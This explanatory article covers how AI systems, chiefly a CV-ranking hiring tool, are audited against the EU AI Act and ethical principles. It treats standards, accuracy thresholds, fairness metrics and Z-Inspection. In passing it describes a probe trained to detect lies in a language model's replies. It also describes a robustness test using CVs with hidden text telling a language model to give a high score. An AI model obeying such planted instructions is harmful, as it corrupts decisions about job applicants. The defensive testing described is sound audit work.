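# How AI systems are assessed against ethical principles and the law, and who pays for it

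## What a full assessment is and who takes part

An assessment of an AI system is a structured check against stated criteria, which may come from a law, from ethical principles such as fairness or privacy, or from a company's own policy. Governments, companies and outside researchers assess software that ranks job applicants or flags welfare claims, as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots. A full assessment also covers the organisation behind the system, because much of what happens to people depends on staff, records and working rules as well as the software.

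One example is a tool that ranks job applicants, which a software company builds and sells to employers. The tool scores each applicant by comparing their CV with the job description, then puts the applicants in order, and a recruiter looks mostly at the top of the list. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, sets its strictest design requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission puts ranking tools of this kind in that category in its worked examples. Recruiters may override the ranking, but the scores are still a primary input to the decision and could push women or people with disabilities down the list. Software that only sorts CV information into a searchable database is not in the high-risk category. The high-risk requirements for hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027, after an amendment in July 2026 delayed them by sixteen months, according to the National Law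 Review.

### The parties

Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the software company is the provider because it develops the system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The employer is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. An employer that builds a ranking tool for itself is both provider and deployer.

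The auditor gathers evidence about the tool and reports on it. The regulators include the market surveillance authority, which is the national body that checks products and can order their correction or withdrawal, and the AI Office, which is the AI regulator within the Commission. A notified body has a role between those of auditor and regulator. It is an organisation, often private, that a state has designated to carry out checks the law requires.

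The applicants bear the consequences, but they usually have no contract with the provider and cannot see the ranking. They do sometimes take an active part. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) includes affected communities among the possible outside auditors, and *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes a loose network of academics, campaigners, investigative journalists and specialised law firms that already does some of this auditing.

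### Kinds of check

An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment, in which the auditor gathers evidence by a stated method and reports a conclusion. A manager who runs ten old CVs through the ranking tool and checks the results against a short checklist has assessed it. To audit it, she would also have to say how she chose the CVs, keep the results, and report a conclusion that others could question. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, adds that the requirements must exist before the audit begins, so that the auditor knows what information to collect.

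ISO/IEC use "conformity assessment" broadly, for any demonstration that something meets specified requirements, whether a product, a company's procedures or a person. The AI Act uses it more narrowly, for the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Certification is a statement by an independent body that the requirements are met. When a provider makes the same statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. Accreditation is an authoritative body's confirmation that a certifier is competent and impartial. None of these statements is a legal guarantee.

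An assessment is first-party, second-party or third-party depending on who performs it. A first-party assessment is the provider's check of its own tool, including a check by a consultant working under the provider's control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the tool, typically an employer considering buying it. A third-party assessment comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no use for the tool.

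Writers on AI often use these labels differently, and the difference concerns who pays the auditor. Hartmann and colleagues call an audit second-party when the developer has hired the auditor, and reserve "third-party" for auditors who have no contract with the developer. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a paid auditor can still be a third party if it is independent, so the label alone does not show who paid. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) allow the audited organisation to pay the auditor if rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. They are affiliated with BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, so they have a stake in the question.

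Some of the confusion about the word "audit" comes from its history. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited accounts to investors. Workplace safety audits also date back to nineteenth-century Britain. Social scientists use the word differently. Their "audit study", in use since the 1950s, is a field experiment to detect discrimination. In a 2004 example, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than similar ones with black-sounding names. Sandvig and colleagues' *Auditing Algorithms* (2014) started the academic literature on auditing software. Mökander finds that people who audit AI include both those who want to provide reassurance, as accountants largely do, and those who want to expose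 problems, as activist researchers largely do.

### Lawful and acceptable

Whether a system is lawful is a separate question from whether it is ethically acceptable. A legal check compares the system with rules that currently bind its provider or deployer. An ethical check compares it with principles that may not be backed by law. This takes more judgement, because someone has to decide what makes a ranking fair, for example, before anyone can measure its fairness. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) points out that most AI systems fall outside the Act's high-risk category, and some uses deserve scrutiny even when they break no law. Conversely, a provider that skips a compulsory procedure breaks the law even if its tool treats everybody well.

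The two answers differed, at least partly, at a public employment service in Barcelona. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) examined about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Analysts at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, searched for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and sent shortlists to employers. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell argues that such a compliance audit, looking only at aggregate rates, would clear the system.

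Her wider audit found gaps between women and men. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's was 0.786, and American practitioners treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.758. In 15 of 20 sectors, women's profiles went to vacancies with lower minimum pay than men's. A city could reasonably find that unacceptable in a public service, whatever the aggregate figures show.

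The comparison with New York has limits. That city's law does not apply in Barcelona, and it requires ratios by race and ethnicity, which the Barcelona records do not include. The closest category they have is country of origin, where the ratios fell well below 0.80, so a real New York audit might also have found disparities. EU and Spanish law set no numerical threshold, but they recognise indirect discrimination, and some of the disparities may be unlawful. The records also omit qualifications and experience, so nobody can tell from them whether equally qualified women were disadvantaged. The case shows a gap between one statute's test and the wider question of discrimination, not between ethics and the law as a whole.

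### What is inside the tool, and how much of it an auditor sees

Suppose the ranking tool contains a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic arranged in layers. Its training data are the examples the developers built it from, say 100,000 old CVs, each with a note of whether the employer invited that person to an interview. Training adjusts numbers called weights until the network's answers come close to those past decisions. After training, the weights stay the same for every applicant. For each new CV, every layer computes a new set of intermediate numbers, called activations.

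The last layer produces raw scores called logits, one for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities. With two answers, "interview" and "reject", and logits $z_1$ and $z_2$, the probability of "interview" is

$$\frac{e^{z_1}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}$$

Logits of 2 and 0 give a probability of 88%, while logits of 0.1 and 0 give about 52%. The recruiter might see the word "interview" in both cases, and only someone with the logits would know that the second applicant was barely selected.

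A probe is a small model that an auditor trains to extract information from the model under audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the procedure. The researcher collects outputs, logits or activations, pairs each item with a known right answer, trains the probe on some of the pairs, and tests it on the rest. In one of their experiments, the probe was trained to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. With the ranking tool, an auditor could train a probe to predict an applicant's sex from the activations. If it predicts well on CVs it wasn't trained on, the network contains information about sex even where the CVs never state it, though that alone would not prove that the ranking depends on it.

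How much of this an auditor can use depends on access, which comes in four kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | With the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs, nothing more | Submits CVs and reads the scores |
| Grey-box | The same, plus a partial view inside, such as logits or written reasoning | Also sees which decisions were close |
| White-box | The weights, the activations and the architecture (the plan of the layers) | Can train a probe on activations |
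| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documents, logs and staff | Can ask where the old CVs came from and how often recruiters override the ranking |

Papers differ somewhat in how they describe access to a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which covers the most capable general-purpose models, includes training data in white-box access. Goyal and colleagues treat access as a scale that runs from the output to the logits and then back through the layers one at a time.

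Outside-the-box access is independent of how much of the model an auditor can see. In Barcelona, the auditor had five years of operational records, but neither she nor Barcelona Activa could see TalentClue's secret matching logic. She could show that disparities existed but not how far the platform, the analysts or the pool of candidates had caused them. Providers commonly resist giving auditors deeper access because they want to protect trade secrets and personal data, and researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs.

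### The six stages

A full assessment of the ranking tool goes through scope, criteria, evidence, tests, verdict and follow-up, in that order.

To set the scope, the auditor decides whether to examine the model alone or together with the job description, the recruiter and the employer's rules for using the list. A questionnaire or a few interviews usually come first. The seven-stage scheme of Ojewale and colleagues, which *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises, starts earlier, with discovering that there is an AI system to examine. Funding can also limit the scope. In Barcelona, the funding conditions restricted the audit to bias and fairness, so the auditors listed privacy and governance as possible risks but did not measure them.

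Next, the auditor needs criteria that the evidence can clearly satisfy or fail. "The tool should be fair" is too vague. Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen criteria for New York's law. Eight cover the statistical analysis of disparities between groups; one of these requires the company to disclose the ratio for every disfavoured group. Three cover governance, such as whether a named party is accountable for the risk of bias, and three cover the company's own risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the statistical analysis. Lam and colleagues added the other six criteria because they doubt that the numbers are reliable unless somebody has examined how the organisation produced them. The audit therefore involves a good deal of judgement before the auditor sees any evidence.

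The provider and the employer then hand over descriptions of the data, earlier test results, policies, and records of who decided what. The auditor reads this evidence, asks for more, and checks that it is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation. Sometimes the records don't exist. For example, Barcelona Activa's analysts did not record the search terms they chose or their reasons for leaving people out.

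An auditor might test the tool by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, or by comparing how often it puts men and women near the top. Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, from indirect verification, in which the company runs them and the auditor examines the work. They base their own procedure on indirect verification because it scales better and because an auditor who grades her own tests may lack critical distance. They concede that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. Under either approach, someone has to choose which outcome to count, and that choice can determine the result. In Barcelona, the figures for men and women looked equal at hiring but unequal at shortlisting.

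The verdict states whether the tool meets each criterion, what the overall outcome is, and how confident the auditor is in it. Lam and colleagues see this verdict as what distinguishes an audit from an impact assessment, which produces an open list of risks with no pass or fail. They want the auditor to publish at least part of the results, and a certificate may follow.

Follow-up is needed because the verdict applies only to the tool as it was when assessed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring, warns that a new model, a rewritten prompt or a different screening rule can alter the behaviour on which an earlier approval rested. The AI Act calls the more serious changes "substantial modifications", meaning unplanned changes that affect the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Certifiers can repeat their checks at intervals, and suspend or withdraw a certificate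 if the tool no longer meets the requirements. Results can also change without any known change to the software. Between 2017 and 2022, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona shrank from about 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 and both rates roughly halved, with no documented retraining.

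## Checking a system against legal requirements

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are broad. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, an unofficial copy of Articles 8 to 15 as they have stood since July 2026, contains no numerical pass mark for a system's performance. To make such a duty checkable, an assessor needs a requirement, a claim about the particular system, a measure, a threshold and evidence.

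### The accuracy duty, worked through

The table applies these steps to the accuracy of the CV-ranking tool. The figures are invented.

| Step | For the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Accuracy appropriate to the tool's purpose, with the level declared in the instructions for use |
| Claim | For office jobs in Ireland, the tool puts suitable applicants in the top 30% of the list |
| Measure | Recall, the share of all suitable applicants who land in the top 30% |
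| Threshold | At least 90% |
| Evidence | 8,000 test applications, recruiters' judgements of them, the tool's scores, the calculation and a signed report |

The claim is hard to write because somebody has to decide who counts as suitable. If the provider used past interview decisions, a tool that copied the recruiters' old mistakes would score well. The provider could instead have three experienced recruiters read each CV without seeing the tool's score and vote on whether the candidate is suitable. That choice is also debatable, but an assessor can see it and question it. Article 10 supports such questioning because it requires good practice in forming assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent".

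The measure matters because suitable applicants are rare. If 400 of the 8,000 are suitable, a tool that rejected everyone would be right 95% of the time but useless. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, therefore recommends declaring separate error rates for each class of case, together with the base rate (here 5%) and the cut-off. The cut-off matters because a recruiter who reads only the first ten names is not using the tool as the provider tested it, so the declared recall does not apply to her.

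Now suppose the tool puts 368 of the 400 suitable applicants in the top 30%, a recall of 92%. The usual 95% margin of error gives

$$0.92 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400}}$$

or roughly 89.3% to 94.7%. The tool passes if the threshold applies to the estimate, and fails if the lower end of the range must also reach 90%. With 1,600 suitable applicants and the same recall, the lower end would be 90.7% and the tool would pass either way, but the recruiters would have to read about 32,000 applications. (The formula treats applicants as independent of one another. People competing for the same vacancy are not, so the true margin is probably wider.)

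Article 9 requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A provider that chose these after seeing the results could pick ones its system passed, so an assessor would check the date on the test plan as well as the results.

The newsletter also recommends setting a schedule for measuring accuracy again after launch, and a threshold for deviation beyond which somebody must act. For example, the provider might repeat the test every quarter and investigate if recall fell below 87%. Without such a threshold, the company could watch the tool get worse without breaking any of its own rules.

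*Article 15*, guidance from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, separates yes-or-no checks, such as whether the provider has documented the tool's accuracy, from those that need judgement, such as whether 90% accuracy is good enough for hiring. Working through the five steps does not remove the need for judgement.

### What an assessor does with Articles 9 to 15

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. The provider must also account for what it learns from monitoring the product after sale. An assessor would read the list of risks, choose a few, and trace each one to a design change and a test of that change.

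The tool might mark down career breaks and so push parents down the list. If the only safeguard against this risk is a warning in the manual, the assessor should ask an engineer why the tool still uses career breaks at all. Article 9 gives priority to removing or reducing a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, with warnings and training as a supplement. The assessor should also ask who judged the remaining risk acceptable, and what result would have led that person to reject it.

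Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also reflect the setting in which people will use the tool, so 100,000 German CVs may not suit a product sold in Ireland. The assessor reads the records of where the CVs came from and why the original employers collected them. She might then pick 200 CVs at random and compare their "interviewed" labels with those employers' files. Data staff should be able to explain which CVs they removed during cleaning, and why.

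Providers must also examine the data for bias, which can require sensitive information such as ethnicity or health. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the July 2026 amendment from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes a new Article 4a on the use of such data. A provider may use them only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The provider must restrict access, record why it needed the data, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. An assessor can check most of this from access logs and deletion records.

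Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically. An assessor can test this by picking an applicant from last month and asking the provider to reconstruct how the tool ranked them, including the software version and the score. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for certain biometric systems. For a hiring tool, the provider decides which events are relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, so two competing tools could keep quite different logs and both comply.

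Article 13 requires instructions that employers can understand and use. They must state the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy and the circumstances that could reduce it, and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The assessor needs to check that the instructions are clear as well as complete, for example by giving them to a recruiter who has never seen the tool and asking her what a score of 70 means.

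Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to override the tool, stop it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. An assessor can quickly confirm that there is an override button, but needs more time to find out whether oversight works. The assessor might sample 100 shortlists and count how often recruiters departed from the ranking. If they almost never did, the tool may be right, or the recruiters may be accepting its rankings without checking them. A trial with a few deliberately wrong rankings would help to distinguish the two.

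Besides accuracy, Article 15 covers robustness and cybersecurity. For the hiring tool, an assessor might submit CVs in unusual layouts, or with hidden text that instructs a language model to give a high score. She would read the security test reports and ask what the developers changed as a result. If the tool keeps learning after sale, she must also check for feedback loops. A tool that decides who gets an interview and then trains on the list of interviewees tends to reinforce its earlier choices.

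### The technical file and the quality management system

Article 11 requires the provider to assemble the evidence in a technical file before the tool goes on sale, and to keep the file up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what the file must contain, starting with the system's purpose, its provider, and its version and relation to earlier versions. The text reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), a legal information service, also lists the test procedures, the data and metrics used, the test logs, and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Annex IV also requires the provider to explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, and this explanation would have to justify the use of recall and the 30% cut-off.

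Much of the work on the file is comparing one document with another. For example, the instructions may state 92% recall based on a test of version 3.1, while employers are running version 3.4. The file would then be out of date even if each document were accurate on its own. Small and medium-sized companies, and since July 2026 somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the file.

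The technical file describes one system, whereas the quality management system required by Article 17 covers how the provider builds, tests and changes its high-risk systems generally. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires written policies, procedures and instructions covering, among other things, design, testing, data handling, risk management, incident reporting and communication with authorities. If a notified body carries out the check, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to submit the quality system's documents and a technical file for every AI system the quality system covers.

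An auditor cannot tell from a written procedure whether staff follow it, so she checks a sample of their work. For the ranking tool, she could list the past two years' software releases, choose some at random, and trace each from the change request through testing and approval to release. She would also ask a developer, without his manager present, what happens when a release fails its test the day before a deadline.

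The size of the sample limits what she can conclude. If staff skipped the test for 5% of releases, a random sample of 20 from a long list would include at least one such release with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

She would need to check 59 releases to raise that to 95%. Finding no skipped tests in 20 releases is therefore good evidence that skipping is not routine, but weak evidence that it never happens.

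The Act allows smaller companies a lighter quality system. The 2026 amendment requires its implementation to be proportionate to the provider's size, but the provider must still keep the rigour needed for its systems to comply. A five-person company could reasonably record approvals in a shared spreadsheet, but not let the person who wrote a change approve it without any test.

### Harmonised standards and the postponed dates

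Without a shared standard, two competent providers could choose different accuracy measures and keep different logs. Harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to narrow these differences. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission explains that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a provider who follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, which is called the "presumption of conformity".

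To make checking workable, standards use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and an annex shows which clause corresponds to which part of the law. Providers can use other methods, but they must then describe them in detail in the technical file. DATUREX, a German data protection firm, reproduces the relevant passage of Annex IV.

The standards are very late. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, later extended to August 2025. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed both deadlines and decided in October 2025 to speed up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final formal vote, with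 the comments held over for the next version. The measures also included a small group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

By late 2026 one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, had completed the process. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, when the Commission published the reference. The other main standards were still drafts. The table combines the Parliament's briefing, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (a Luxembourg data sheet from July 2026) and catalogue entries for individual drafts.

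| Requirement | Standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | In force since 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| Data and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logs, transparency, human oversight (Articles 12 to 14) | prEN 18229, in three parts | Drafts |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |

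The planned date for the cybersecurity standard comes from iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and earlier deadlines are a reason to treat it with caution. Accuracy is less well covered. The main European drafts in the Luxembourg sheet include a standard for evaluating computer vision, but none for accuracy in general. An international draft, ISO/IEC 4213, covers measuring performance in classification and recommendation, which is closer to what a CV-ranking tool does. For now, the tool's provider has no harmonised standard to settle whether recall is the right measure.

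This delay is one reason the EU changed the timetable. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law of 8 July 2026, links late standards and late national preparations to a heavier compliance burden than expected. The new date for hiring tools, 2 December 2027, applies to all the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The extra time helps providers only if the remaining standards arrive well before those dates, because companies need time to test their systems against a standard after it is published.

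A separate dispute concerns who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public could not see which organisations the experts came from. The Commission replied that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee and that it checks the final texts but does not draft their technical content. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. The complaint had some substance, because a seemingly technical detail, such as how error is measured, can decide which products pass.

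### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Many companies will first encounter another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which was published in 2023 and sets out requirements for an AI management system. Organisations anywhere in the world can seek certification against it. A certifier reads the company's AI policy, risk assessments and assessments of how its systems may affect people. It also interviews managers about their responsibilities and checks that the company audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. An annex to the standard lists 38 reference controls on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the company must justify which ones it applies.

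The certifier does not test the ranking tool. Suppose the company's procedure requires an accuracy test before each release, with a pass mark of 60% recall. The certifier can confirm that staff ran the test, recorded the result and obtained approval. It may well ask how the company chose 60%, but the standard sets no minimum recall. The certificate may also cover only one department or product line, so an employer reading a sales brochure should check that the certificate's written scope includes the hiring tool.

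An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. EN 18286 covers similar organisational matters but was written for Article 17 of the Act. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft turned that article into controls that an organisation can implement and audit. ISO/IEC 42001 approaches risk from the organisation and its objectives, although it also requires the company to consider effects on individuals and society. The European draft standard on risk management excludes risks faced by organisations, according to *AI Risk Management*, its entry at the German standards body DIN. A company with a good ISO/IEC 42001 system would probably have many of the necessary processes in place, but it would still have to show that they cover each legal duty.

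ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to certifiers. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The audit team must know about both AI and auditing, and the certifier must allow enough time for the size of the organisation and the nature of its AI work. The general standard already bars certifiers from consulting on the management systems they certify, and requires surveillance visits between full audits. A better-qualified auditor will ask better questions about that 60% pass mark. But the certificate is still about the management system, so an employer who wants to know how well the tool ranks people needs the test results.

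### Turning the Act into benchmarks

Benchmarks are a more direct approach, in which an assessor gives every system the same test and compares the scores. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues made an early attempt in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a joint project of ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that sells AI evaluations. They derived technical requirements for large language models from broad principles behind the Act, such as transparency and fairness, and matched those requirements with existing benchmarks. They tested 12 models and found weaknesses, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness.

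COMPL-AI showed that part of the Act could be turned into software that anyone can run. Of the five steps, it supplied requirements, measures and evidence. The Act contains no legal threshold, so a provider could compare a score of 0.8 out of 1 with those of rival models but could not use it to establish compliance. COMPL-AI's claims also concerned general-purpose models, whereas the high-risk requirements concern a system with an intended purpose. A model could do well on a general fairness benchmark and still rank CVs badly once a company had added its own instructions and screening rules.

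Official work has moved slowly since then. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and the Luxembourg data sheet lists international drafts on evaluating language-processing systems and on testing AI more generally. For general-purpose models, the Commission points developers to a code of practice. According to the European Parliament briefing, it had not yet requested any harmonised standards for these models as of October 2026. Only a harmonised standard can give the presumption of conformity, so no benchmark score has that legal effect yet.

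### Do the checks reward paperwork?

Critics of this kind of assessment argue that it rewards companies for producing documents. They can point to good evidence in the current rules. The only harmonised standard in force covers the provider's organisation and procedures. The draft on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but, as DIN notes, does not specify acceptable levels. Most of the yes-or-no items in the Fraunhofer guidance concern whether a report or test evidence exists.

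The provider that sets its threshold at 60% could pass the test with a tool that leaves 160 of the 400 suitable applicants outside the top 30%. It would have a dated plan, a signed report, an accurate figure in the instructions and a well-organised quality system. A rival whose tool placed 92% of suitable applicants in the top 30% might do worse in an assessment if it kept poor records, even though it treated applicants better.

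The defenders' best reply is that the records let others challenge the company's claims. Once the provider has declared a figure and kept the test data, someone else can repeat the calculation, and Article 13 requires the information in the instructions to be correct. Records can also expose faults that a single test would miss, such as repeatedly releasing software without approval. The law also gives an assessor grounds to reject the low threshold, because accuracy must be "appropriate" and Article 8 requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If an ordinary keyword search found 85% of the suitable applicants in the same test, a tool that found 60% would be very hard to defend, even if its paperwork were good.

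This reply depends on an assessor who has the time and skill to rerun tests and question thresholds, and who does so. It is weaker for hiring tools than for some other systems, because the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. The high-risk requirements have not begun to apply, so nobody can yet settle the question by comparing tools that passed these checks with tools that never faced them. From the texts alone, the objection seems right about the yes-or-no items but wrong about the Act as a whole, since a provider with perfect records can still fail on whether its system's accuracy is appropriate or its remaining risk acceptable.

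## Assessing a system against ethical principles

An employer whose ranking tool meets every legal requirement still has to decide whether it is right to rank people this way. Ethical principles are meant to help with that decision, but they are even less specific than the law. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI published guidelines based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system reached its result). *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) explains that the group turned these into seven requirements, such as human oversight, privacy and non-discrimination, but did not tie any of them to a particular use.

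### Why a principle gives no pass mark

The pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca includes fairness in its published AI principles. An internal document expands this into a promise to treat "people and communities fairly and equitably" in the design, process and outcomes of its systems. An auditor cannot tell from this wording which groups to compare, on which outcome, or how big a difference would be too big. The 0.80 ratio that American practitioners use in hiring does set a threshold, but it is a convention of employment practice and does not follow from the idea of fairness.

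Autonomy is even harder to assess. The number of times recruiters depart from the ranking gives some indication of their freedom to decide, but it doesn't measure the freedom of applicants, who have no chance to respond to the ranking.

Principles also conflict. Checking for bias against disabled applicants, for example, requires health data, and collecting it reduces those applicants' privacy. To set a pass mark, an assessor would have to decide how much privacy is worth giving up for how much fairness, and neither principle specifies that. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the main purpose of ethics metrics in a company is to start debates that influence design, not to certify a system as "ethical". That seems sensible within a company, but it gives outsiders little help in deciding whether to trust the product.

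### When fairness measures conflict

Even an assessor who cares only about fairness has to choose how to measure it. Suppose a city uses a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, and a "true case" is an application that contains a serious error. The invented figures below describe two groups of applicants. In both groups, 80% of the flagged applications are true cases, and the model misses 20% of the true cases.

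| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Sound applications | 500 | 800 |
| Sound applications flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone in group A who has filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to face an investigation as a similar person in group B. The cause is the different share of true cases. Write $p$ for that share, $v$ for the share of flagged people who are true cases, and $s$ for the share of true cases that the model flags. Then

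$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times s$$

If $v$ and $s$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the false-positive rates must also differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or never detects a true case.

The city could lower group A's rate of wrongful flags to 5%, which allows only 25 of them. If flags must still be right 80% of the time, the model can catch only 100 of the 500 true cases in group A. If a better model still caught 400 with only 25 wrongful flags, its flags would be right 94% of the time in group A and 80% in group B, so a flag would be stronger evidence against an applicant in group A than against one in group B. The city could also equalise the rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B, but this would help nobody.

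Which measure should take priority depends on what happens after a flag. The false-positive rate matters a great deal if a flag leads to a home visit, but missed cases probably matter more if it leads to an offer of help with the form. The assessor should also ask where the 50% and 20% come from, because if investigators looked harder at group A in the past, they would have found more errors there.

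### Z-Inspection, step by step

Z-Inspection is a method for organising these arguments about a particular system. It began when computer scientists tried to apply the EU guidelines to a real product and found that they could assess its technical properties but could not answer the medical or ethical questions. By 2023 the group had used it on four healthcare systems and on one that monitors heather fields by satellite. Vetter and colleagues developed and used the method themselves, so their account of its merits is not independent.

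In the set-up phase, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, and whether anyone has a conflict of interest. The members are volunteers and are not paid by the system's owners. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 people. Their example team of 15 has a leader, a note-taker, two of the system's owners, three specialists in the field, three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the end users. For a hiring tool, the end user is the recruiter. The method also has a role for people whom the system affects, such as patients, but the example team does not include any.

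Next, the owners present the system in workshops, and the team writes scenarios of its use. For the ranking tool, one scenario might follow a recruiter with one afternoon to review 300 applications, and another might follow an applicant returning to work after four years of caring for a parent. Owners tend to steer the discussion, so the team presses them for claims that evidence could contradict.

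The members then split up by profession, and each group writes its own list of problems before reading the others'. They first describe the problems in their own vocabulary, then map each one to the EU requirements. In an assessment of a system that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, members complained that it was hard to see how an image led to its severity score. They mapped this problem to human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

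The mapping helps a radiologist explain why a technical complaint is also an ethical one, but it depends on judgement. In the same assessment, more than 40 experts raised over 50 problems, and different groups often assigned similar problems to quite different requirements. The team wrote a program to find the overlaps before its members agreed on a final list.

The team also identifies conflicts between values, using a catalogue of common ones such as accuracy versus fairness. It then considers whether each conflict can be resolved or eased. If it can't, the team recommends that the owners say openly which value they are prioritizing and why. If more data or better testing would ease the conflict, the team recommends that. Some conflicts turn out to be false because another option satisfies both values.

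The recommendations are not binding, and owners can withhold information or ignore the results. In past assessments, the volunteers also had too little time for code reviews, security reviews or deliberate attacks on the system. Vetter and colleagues compare the process to scientific peer review. The comparison is fair with regard to the quality of the comments, but nobody in Z-Inspection has a power like a journal editor's to reject a paper.

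The method is still in use. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes its application to a tool that predicts type 2 diabetes from genetic risk scores, and notes that it does not cover legal questions in detail. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) suggests that such an assessment can help a provider prepare to comply with the Act. This is plausible because much of the same evidence would be useful for both, but the provider would still have to assemble the technical file.

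### ALTAI and the fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the same expert group issued in 2020, is much cheaper to use. It is a questionnaire, also available as a web tool, that an organisation fills in about its own system, and nobody checks the answers. Vetter and colleagues found many of its questions on cyberattacks irrelevant to devices that were never connected to the internet, and some of its advice too abstract to act on, such as a recommendation that the system match "the variety of preferences and abilities in society". They still think it a good starting point, and it probably is, because a provider working through it might notice that nobody had thought about how rejected applicants could complain.

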